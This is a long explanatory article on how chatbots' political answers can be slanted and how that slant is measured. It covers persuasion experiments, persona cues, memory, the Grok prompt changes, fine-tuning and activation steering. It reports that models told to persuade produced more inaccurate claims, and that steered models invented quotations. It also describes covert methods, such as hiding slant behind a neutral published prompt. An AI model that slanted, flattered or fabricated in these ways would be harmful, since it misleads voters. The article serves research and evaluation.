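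Operators can change such instructions within minutes, for all users at once, and undo the change just as quickly. They can also use instructions to prevent slant. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* uses written constraints in the prompt to reduce bias and invented facts, because this is easier than fine-tuning (training a finished model further) or building a separate application. Wahl.chat's ban on judgemental adjectives is another such constraint, as is a neutrality instruction that researchers have tested on readers.

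### Slanted answers from accurate facts

The most obvious kind of steering is an instruction to take a stance, such as recommending one party. An operator can also steer more subtly, without requiring false statements, by having the model choose facts that suit one side, order them to that side's advantage, use friendly or hostile words, or leave out objections.

Imagine that Party D's programme contains this passage:

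> From 2028, drivers will pay €5 a day to enter the centre of a large city. Care workers on night shifts are exempt. All the revenue will go to buses and trams. Until new lines open in 2030, some commuters from the outskirts will have no alternative to the car.

A voter asks what Party D plans for city traffic. Here are three possible answers:

1. "Party D would put new money into buses and trams, with new lines from 2030. Drivers would contribute €5 a day in the centres of large cities from 2028, and care workers on night shifts would pay nothing."
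2. "Party D would make drivers pay €5 a day to enter the centre of a large city from 2028, even though some commuters from the outskirts would have no alternative to the car until 2030."
3. "Party D admits that some commuters from the outskirts will have no alternative to the car until new lines open in 2030. It would still charge drivers €5 a day in the centres of large cities from 2028. Only care workers on night shifts would be exempt, and the revenue would go to buses and trams."

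The passage supports every claim in all three answers, so each would get a perfect score for faithfulness. Each would also pass a test of positional accuracy, since Party D does want the charge. But the first answer favours the party by leaving out the commuters who have no alternative, and the second favours its opponents by leaving out the exemption and how the money would be used.

An evaluator checking for missing facts would catch both of these but not the third answer, which contains everything in the passage. Its slant comes from the order of the facts and from the words "admits", "still" and "only". If the buses came first and the commuters last, the same facts would read like a transport plan with a temporary drawback.

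Slant is hard to prove from a single answer, because any short summary has to leave something out and put something first. A better test is to ask the same question about a rival party whose plan has similar costs and benefits. If the chatbot puts the benefits first for one party and the costs first for the other across many subjects, the difference is unlikely to be an accident.

An operator can also restrict which sources the software may search. In this example, the operator could limit it to the website of a drivers' association, which might describe the charge and the stranded commuters but not the new tram lines. The answer would then be one-sided even if the system prompt demanded strict neutrality and the model followed it perfectly. Every link would work, and every cited page would support its sentence. An evaluator would have to look at the documents the software was not allowed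 to search to find the slant.

### What instructions to persuade do to accuracy

An operator who wants to change voters' minds can go further and instruct the model to argue for a position throughout a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested such instructions in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered a politically balanced set of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

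All the models were told to persuade, but the suggested method varied. The simplest instruction, which only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, more than any other method. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the simplest instruction.

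The emphasis on facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. The table shows the share of their claims that the fact-check rated accurate.

| Model | Other persuasion instructions | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

This happened even though the instruction asked for high-quality facts. Under that instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. At those rates, a participant would have read nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. A model probably uses the best-established facts first, so asking it to keep supplying more will lead it to claims with less support.

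A language model with web search fact-checked the claims, rating each from 0 to 100, and ratings above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations, but the model may still misjudge individual claims. Across all models and instructions, 81 percent of the claims counted as accurate.

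These comparisons show that one way of persuading produces more errors than others. Every model in them was trying to persuade, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a chatbot loses when its operator switches from informing voters to persuading them.

The errors don't seem to be what changed people's minds. In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were true. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also says that inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasive power, but that this doesn't mean false information persuades better. An operator who wants to persuade voters therefore doesn't need false claims, but may end up spreading more of them.

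Operators can also steer a conversation by choosing among a model's draft answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 drafts, and the second model picked one. For two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The smaller Llama model, which can run on cheap hardware, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This method also left the chatbot's model unchanged, although training the second model took more than 56,000 conversations.

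Giving the model information about the user made much less difference. The participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, party and other details, added only about 0.4 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personal details at 15.9 points, and at 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conditions, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average condition.

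Lin and colleagues ran a companion study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that comes closer to an election campaign. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random. It was instructed to be respectful, keep to the facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

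The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100. Participants who had opposed that candidate moved more than existing supporters did. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

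These effects are much smaller than those on policy issues in the British experiments. One likely reason is that most American voters already had firm views on Trump. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, on which far fewer people will have made up their minds, and found an effect of more than ten points. This suggests that voters are easiest to steer on less familiar subjects, which are also the ones they are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

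Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The same pattern appeared in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections, and with different models. Vargiu and Nai think it may reflect an imbalance in what the models learned. Even if an operator gave two campaign chatbots identical instructions to be truthful, voters on one side would receive more false claims.

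Both studies probably overstate what a chatbot could achieve in a real campaign. Their participants had volunteered and heard from no opponent during the conversation. People outside a survey may not want to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about transport policy. However, participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more careful than the users in experiments on hidden steering.

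### When the user supplies the cue

Users can also tilt the answers unintentionally, because a remark about their own politics becomes part of the text that the model continues. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten German state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They then repeated the questions after introducing a well-known politician, such as Friedrich Merz, the leader of the CDU/CSU's members of parliament. The prompt presented the politician either as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz") or as a role for the model to play ("You are Friedrich Merz"), and gave the politician's party, gender, year of birth and education.

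An earlier version of the paper, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), contains the detailed scores for GPT-3.5. The table shows some of these scores, calculated with Wahl-O-Mat's points system. Alice Weidel leads the AfD's members of parliament.

| Introduction | Match with CDU/CSU | Match with Greens | Match with AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| "I am" Merz | 63.4% | 53.5% | 50.2% |
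| "You are" Merz | 67.8% | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| "I am" Weidel | 62.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% |
| "You are" Weidel | 63.8% | 45.8% | 55.9% |

With either introduction, the answers moved towards the politician's party and its neighbours and away from the other side, but only partly. Even when the model was in the role of Weidel, its answers agreed more with the CDU/CSU than with the AfD.

Models differed widely in how far they moved. With Merz as the politician, agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by over 24 percent for GPT-4o, over 12 percent for Cohere's Command R+ and just over 2 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's small change may reflect its reluctance to take sides more than resistance to steering. Without a politician in the prompt, it scored 53.6 percent for agreement with the CDU/CSU, but only 14.8 percent when Batzner and colleagues counted only exact matches. The rest came from half points,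 given when either Claude or the party was neutral and the other was not, which happened on nearly 80 percent of the statements. Since parties rarely choose "neutral", the neutral answer must usually have been Claude's. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would score at least 50 percent with every party.

Researchers often use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Batzner and colleagues reject the term for their results because "I am" and "You are" prompts had nearly the same effect. If the model were flattering the user, it should have adapted less when it was only playing a role. They prefer "persona-based steerability" because it describes the change in the answers without assuming a motive. The term is sensible, but the experiment doesn't rule out flattery, since two different causes can produce similar shifts. A model may also treat "I am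 Friedrich Merz" as an invitation to role-play, because the user is very unlikely to be him.

The experiment measured the models' own answers to political statements. It does not show whether a chatbot would also describe the Greens' programme differently to a CDU supporter than to a Green supporter. That would be the more serious fault for a voter looking for information.

ChatGPT can carry such cues from one conversation to another. Users can write custom instructions, which apply to every chat, and the memory feature stores details from past conversations unless the user switches it off. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used three new accounts to simulate a user with typical Republican views, one with typical Democratic views and one with no stated views. They gave ChatGPT (running on GPT-4o) the first two users' opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination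 and diversity programmes but never named a party. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested local school choice, a secure border and term limits for Congress to the user whose custom instructions contained Republican views. It suggested more equal school funding, electoral reform and clean energy to the user whose instructions contained Democratic views. All its answers on voter registration supported keeping it, but only those for the Democratic and neutral users mentioned problems with the current system. The instructions thus steered users by omission, and neither the Republican nor the Democratic user would have known what was missing.

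The answers to some questions depended less on the users' politics. Those on the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone, as were the lists of recent scientific developments. The choice of news stories varied a lot, but not in line with the users' politics.

The evidence for the political pattern comes from the content of the answers, because the study's statistical measure is too weak to show it. That measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Republican and Democratic answers had an average similarity of 0.24, whether the chatbot used memory or custom instructions. But when the Republican answers produced with memory were compared with those produced with custom instructions, the average was only 0.23, even though the views were the same. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most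 questions only once per setting, so some of the differences between users will be due to chance.

The memory feature also stored the two sets of views unequally. ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes after a single message. It met the Republican user's opposition with counterarguments over 20 messages and saved it only when the researchers directly told it to remember. The order of the conversations may have played a part, since ChatGPT first ignored support for gun rights in 11 messages and later saved it at once. But if the imbalance is real, ChatGPT would adapt more readily to some users' politics than to others'.

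### Grok, partisan chatbots and party chatbots

The best-known political changes to a chatbot's system prompt involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions from users of the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to produce a specific response on a political topic, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. In July, the company added a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed instructions in a software update and said the underlying model was not the cause.

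In the same month, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead, according to Brookings. Brookings also cites a test in which the New York Times put the same political questions to the May and July versions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

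Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning. But xAI was also changing the instructions in these months, so comparing two versions of the finished chatbot can't separate the two causes. An overnight fix is also much easier to make in a prompt than in training. Grok moved to the right on the Political Compass, a quiz with 62 statements, but the Pew Research Center's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Changing the answers to some prominent questions evidently did not give it a consistent new ideology.

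Two of the seven chatbots in Brookings' test come from companies that openly cater to conservatives. One of them, Arya, from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question and fell into the rightmost category on Pew's scale. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70, while nearly all the other chatbots gave both 50 or refused. But Brookings asked every question three times, and Arya's answers varied on 42.5 percent of them. It also garbled some replies, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree".

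Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, is a real example of steering by choice of sources. It runs on the search service Perplexity, and in Brookings' test it cited only a handful of conservative outlets. Its answers still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others on topics such as Trump's appearance at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. With so little relevant material, the model probably relied on what it had learned in training.

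Restricting a chatbot's sources may still affect its answers to other kinds of questions. A chatbot can say whether it agrees with a general statement in a quiz without using any source, but it depends far more on the articles it receives when a user asks what a senator said last week. Brookings did not test questions of that kind.

Chatbots run by parties, like that of the Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate, are partisan too, but users can at least see who runs them. Chatbots that imitate politicians can be more confusing. Batzner and colleagues report that by April 2025, users of Character.ai, a platform for chatting with invented or real characters, had created 22 versions of Alice Weidel, which had together taken part in more than 341,000 chats. The most popular version scored only 58 percent for agreement with the AfD's official positions, while a character with no opinions would score 50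 percent. Someone who used it to find out what the AfD wants would have learned very little, even though its name suggests that it reflects the views of the party's leadership.

### What operators disclose

Users rarely see the instructions behind an answer. xAI's published prompts are a partial exception, and wahl.chat's developers made their tool's code public. But a published prompt doesn't show which sites the search excludes, what the memory feature has added about the user, or how the company trained the model, all of which can also steer a chatbot's answers. Outsiders also can't easily verify that the published prompt is the one in use.

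OpenAI's help pages explain how to view, delete and switch off memories, but according to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, they don't explain how ChatGPT selects memories from past chats or combines them when it answers. Even a user who knows the feature is on can't tell whether it has affected an answer about immigration. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu recommend that companies leave such features off until the user turns them on, and that chatbots stop personalising answers to requests for information.

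Changes between versions are also hard to track. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer in Brookings' quizzes, always with added context, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often. Brookings discovered this by rerunning the test and could only guess that Anthropic had added safeguards. Batzner and colleagues want companies to document their choice of training data and any change that affects how a particular version behaves.

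OpenAI and Anthropic have developed their own tests of political bias. Brookings criticises them for publishing too little for outsiders to judge whether the tests measure the same thing or whether a company could game them. OpenAI tested 500 prompts but gave few details of how it had written them. Without a shared public test, voters mostly have to rely on companies' assurances, or on researchers happening to test for the relevant problem before the chatbot's instructions change again.

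## Changing a model's slant by training or by editing its internal activity

Chatbots with no political instructions still tend to give left-of-centre answers to questionnaires, as the German tests with Wahl-O-Mat statements found. This lean comes from training, and developers can shift it with further training. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can also shift it by changing the numbers the model calculates while it writes.

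### Where the default lean comes from

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict the next word in a text. This step, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a text but often fails to answer a question. Given "Should the state raise taxes on the rich?", it may add four more survey questions. Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They usually follow this with training on ratings, in which people or other models compare several answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind rated higher.

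In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B to find out which training stage produces the lean. They gave each version US policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers then placed each version's most common answers on a left–right scale calculated from the voters' answers, with negative scores on the Democratic side.

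The base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party, except for Llama on the 2022 questions. Its score there was −1.73, already between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three models were close to strong Democrats. They scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, where strong Democrats averaged −3.06, and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions, where strong Democrats averaged −2.53. The table shows how far left tuning moved each model.

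| Model | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

A base model near the centre is not necessarily moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues also counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated how much a voter's or model's answers vary:

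variance = 1 − *m*²

Here *m* is the average of all the answers. The variance ranges from 0 for someone who always takes the same side to 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter's variance was about 0.79, which means taking one side 73 percent of the time. For strong partisans it was 0.61, or about 81 percent. The base models' answers were at least as mixed as the median voter's. Tuning made them more liberal and as consistent as those of strong partisans.

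In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) tested five older base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the political centre, but so would a model that picked its answers at random. On average, 42 percent of the base models' replies were unusable, and Rozado's own reading of a sample of replies matched the automatic classification only 56 percent of the time. Rozado therefore called the result inconclusive.

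The newer comparison is more convincing because the three base models usually gave the same answer whichever option came first. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose the first option every time.

The comparison shows when the lean appears but not what causes it. Rozado points out that a lean in the pretraining text might not show until a model has learned to answer questions coherently, even if the tuning is politically neutral. Other possible causes are the instructions given to the people who rate answers, their cultural norms, and training examples written by ChatGPT, which could pass its lean on to other companies' models. Any of these could produce a lean that the company didn't intend. Tuning copies of the same base model with different groups of raters would help separate these causes.

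The lean also varies by issue. Across 43 tuned models and eight issue areas, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models were furthest left on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between those two averages. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The models looked much more moderate when Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to vote as members of Congress instead of answering as voters.

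A default lean may matter less for persuasion than deliberate steering. In a randomised experiment by the same team, voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Unsteered models had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes, and the results ruled out any effect large enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful one. Models instructed to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than ten percentage points compared with unsteered models. The experiment did not test whether an unsteered model describes one party's plans more favourably than another's.

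### Fine-tuning towards a position

A developer who wants a particular slant can continue the training with texts that have it. At each word of an example text, the software checks how likely the model thought that word was and calculates an error, usually called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

If a training example calls a party's railway plan "ambitious" and the model gave that word a probability of 20 percent, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 45 percent, the loss would be 0.80. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Over thousands of examples, these adjustments change how the model writes about subjects the examples don't mention.

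A system prompt could produce the same change in the probability of "ambitious", but it has to be included every time the model is used. Fine-tuning stores the change in the model itself, so an operator could publish a neutral system prompt and readers could not detect the slant from it.

Rozado showed in 2024 that a small amount of text can change a model's political slant. To make LeftWingGPT, Rozado fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 34,434 snippets from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, books by left-leaning writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had generated. RightWingGPT's 31,848 snippets came from publications such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative* and from writers such as Thomas Sowell. Each collection was about as long as 60 or 70 books, a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data.

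Both models moved in the intended direction on political orientation tests. Rozado trained a third, DepolarizingGPT, on 14,293 snippets meant to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives, and it ended up nearer the centre, so the same method can reduce a lean as well as create one. Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a customer with no access to the model's parameters could do this.

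Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to shift models toward more specific political positions. They divided American politics into five positions: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. They sorted 447 politicians into these groups based on which members of Congress sponsored bills together. They turned the politicians' public statements into questions and answers, and added exercises such as filling gaps in party manifestos and ranking five statements from most to least agreeable.

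The training had two steps. The first gave each model a general left, right or centre position, and the second moved the left and right versions to one of the narrower positions. The three starting models were Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, the setting they chose needs 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 new parameters, less than 1 percent of the original 16.8 million. The training ran on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

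Fine-tuning separated distant political positions far more than a prompt that only named the ideology did. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the gap between the Progressive-Left and Center versions was 2.44 points with a prompt and 7.38 with fine-tuning. On the Political Coordinates test, the gap between Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right was 4.2 points with a prompt and 28.5 with fine-tuning, on a scale from −100 to 100. Also naming the ideology in a fine-tuned model's prompt added little.

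Neighbouring positions were much harder to separate. On the Political Compass, the gap between Progressive-Left and Left-Wing grew only from 0.74 to 1.03 points, and the gap between Right-Wing and Conservative-Right reached 1.88. Neither gap was statistically significant.

In another test, the models decided which of 1,000 bills in Congress they would co-sponsor, and each received an ideology score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Real Progressive-Left and Left-Wing politicians differed by about 0.13 on average. The Llama-3 versions of these two groups were 0.11 apart with prompting alone, but only 0.014 apart after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning slightly widened the gap for Phi-2 and Mistral, so the narrowing may have more to do with Llama-3 than with the method, although Paschalides and colleagues describe it as a general weakness of fine-tuning.

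So a campaign could cheaply build a generally left-wing or right-wing chatbot, but it would have more trouble making one that reliably takes one wing's side in a party's internal dispute. During training, every model also had standing instructions saying that it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology", without saying which. It is unclear how much of the slant would remain in a chatbot with ordinary, neutral instructions.

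### Adding a direction while the model writes

Activation steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the previous layer's output into a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each. If these lists differ consistently between left-wing and right-wing texts, an engineer can find the difference and add some of it to the lists while the model generates text.

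In the simplest method, the engineer runs two groups of texts through the model, averages the lists for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction *v*. At each step of a new answer, the software then changes the model's current list *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of only two numbers. Two Republican texts produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two Democratic texts produce (1, 5) and (3, 7), which average (2, 6). The direction is then *v* = (5, 2) − (2, 6) = (3, −4).

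Partway through an answer, the model's current list is (3, 4). With α = 0.5, the list becomes (3, 4) + 0.5 × (3, −4) = (4.5, 2), which is very close to the Republican average. With α = −0.5, it becomes (1.5, 6), which is very close to the Democratic average. The later layers continue from the changed list, so the next words are more like those that usually follow Republican or Democratic text.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023. At each layer, Tam trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict a tweet's party from the model's internal activity. The probes did little better than guessing in the first few layers but very well from layer 14, with an AUC of 0.945 and Cohen's *d* of 1.94 at layer 18.

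AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Pure guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a group (the standard deviation):

*d* = (average Republican score − average Democratic score) ÷ standard deviation

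With a standard deviation of 10 points, a *d* of 1.94 would put the averages 19.4 points apart. When Tam asked the model to name the party behind each tweet, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. Tweets with no political content, such as holiday greetings, explain part of this shortfall, but the model's internal numbers also contain more information about party than its answers do.

These results come from the trained probe. Subtracting averages at the same layer gave an AUC of only 0.715. Subtraction gives a large weight to any activation whose average differs between the parties, even if that activation also varies a lot within each party. A probe can learn to give such activations less weight.

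Tam then shifted the model's internal activity along the probe's direction while it completed 150 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would". The model wrote that every American would have comprehensive health insurance when shifted to the left, but when shifted to the right it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed a warning about a 20 to 30 percent tax increase to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam could not trace that quotation to Brooks. Other completions also attributed invented statements to real people, usually ones whose politics matched the direction of the shift. This may be worse for voters than a change of tone, because a named source makes a claim more believable.

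The published examples are less consistent than Tam's description of "systematic and predictable changes" suggests. When pushed to the right, the model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with a list of medical associations that opposed repeal. The model generated an invented condemnation by Barack Obama when it was pushed to the left on adding judges to the Supreme Court, an idea with more support among Democrats. Tam describes types of change but does not report how often the model's position moved in the intended direction.

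The direction also affected the model's answers to some questions that weren't openly political. Asked for the best places to move to in the US, the model named Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other cheap cities when pushed to the right. Its advice on home energy barely changed.

Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical note, but the one about Medicare for All described the policy as a step back for patients. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, that later layers may restore it, or that the model's general lean may be spread throughout its parameters.

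The two-number example suggests another possible reason. Removing the direction from (3, 4) gives (3.84, 2.88), which is much closer to the Republican average than to the Democratic one because zero on the scale is not halfway between the parties. An engineer who wants a neutral answer would first have to find the halfway point, which may differ from subject to subject.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether steering works across languages. They first gave the Political Compass test to seven open models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instructions. Larger models were generally more left-wing and libertarian, and answers in English were among the furthest in that direction. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often didn't follow the pattern. A voter could therefore get a different slant from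 the same model by switching languages.

The steering experiment used only one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers subtracted averages as in the example above, but separately for each attention head, a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. They picked the 256 heads, a quarter of the total, that best distinguished liberal from conservative English texts. In English, the answers moved the intended way with all 11 wordings. The directions computed from English texts also moved answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

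In some languages, however, the model stopped giving usable answers. The table shows the average number of unusable answers to the test's 62 statements at a medium strength.

| Language | No steering | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

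When the researchers steered the Turkish version towards liberal answers, more than half of the replies were useless, so its apparent political position depends on the rest. The strength of the steering may be part of the problem, because it pushed each selected head by 25 standard deviations, far beyond what ordinary text would produce.

### Quiz answers and party programmes

These experiments show that people can change a model's political answers without writing any political instructions. But they measured quiz answers, simulated votes and completed sentences. None tested how a steered model describes a party's plans when given passages from the party's programme.

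A steered model that is given the passages might still report the facts correctly and slant only their order and wording, as in the Party D example. Tam's invented quotations suggest that steering could also lead a model to add claims the passages don't contain, which would be worse. A researcher could test for both by giving the original and steered versions of one model the same passages about several parties, then comparing the answers for errors, omissions and tone.

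The risk also depends on who controls the model. Activation steering requires access to the model's internal activity, so the developers of wahl.chat could not have used it on GPT-4o, although OpenAI could. WAHLWEISE ran on Llama 3, which its developers could have steered or fine-tuned.

### Training and testing for even-handedness

Developers use the same kind of training to reduce slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which rewards the model for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that a reader could not identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024. It also puts rules into Claude's system prompt, including one to use neutral terminology and, as Fortune (2025) reports, one to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing opposing views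 in a way that people on each side would recognise and support.

To check the result, Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as one about the Democrats' healthcare policy and one about the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to jokes. A second model, the grader, checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. Separate scores measure how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

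In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 percent, GPT-5 at 89 percent and Llama 4 at 66 percent. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.1, 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent.

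The models were not tested under the same conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, and Claude's included newly added rules on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Each of 100 topics has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. On the US border, for example, one asks about "racist border militarization" and another states that the country "is being invaded". A grader then looks for five faults:

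- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. They did worse on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

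OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure could be low even if many political answers were biased, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, a tenth of those could be biased and the total would still be only 0.01 percent. The test also leaves out web search, which could be the source of much of the slant in answers about candidates.

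Both companies use models to grade models' answers. Anthropic graded its test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. Sonnet 4.5's grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92 percent of pairs and with Opus 4.1's on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time.

These figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The six models passed about 90 percent of the pairs on average, and two graders that each passed a random 90 percent would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If tuning has given the graders a similar lean, as it did the three models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, they may also agree because they all rate the same slanted phrases as neutral.

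The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the weakest model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Readers' own ratings of slant, used in a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, avoid the blind spots that models share but are affected by the readers' politics.

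Anthropic also acknowledges that its test focuses on US politics, covers only the first answer in a conversation, and gives every topic the same weight. The test would also be awkward to adapt to Germany. The seven parties in Atkinson and Saproza's study make 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2) instead of the single pair in a two-party comparison, and a chatbot could treat the two largest parties equally well while neglecting the rest.

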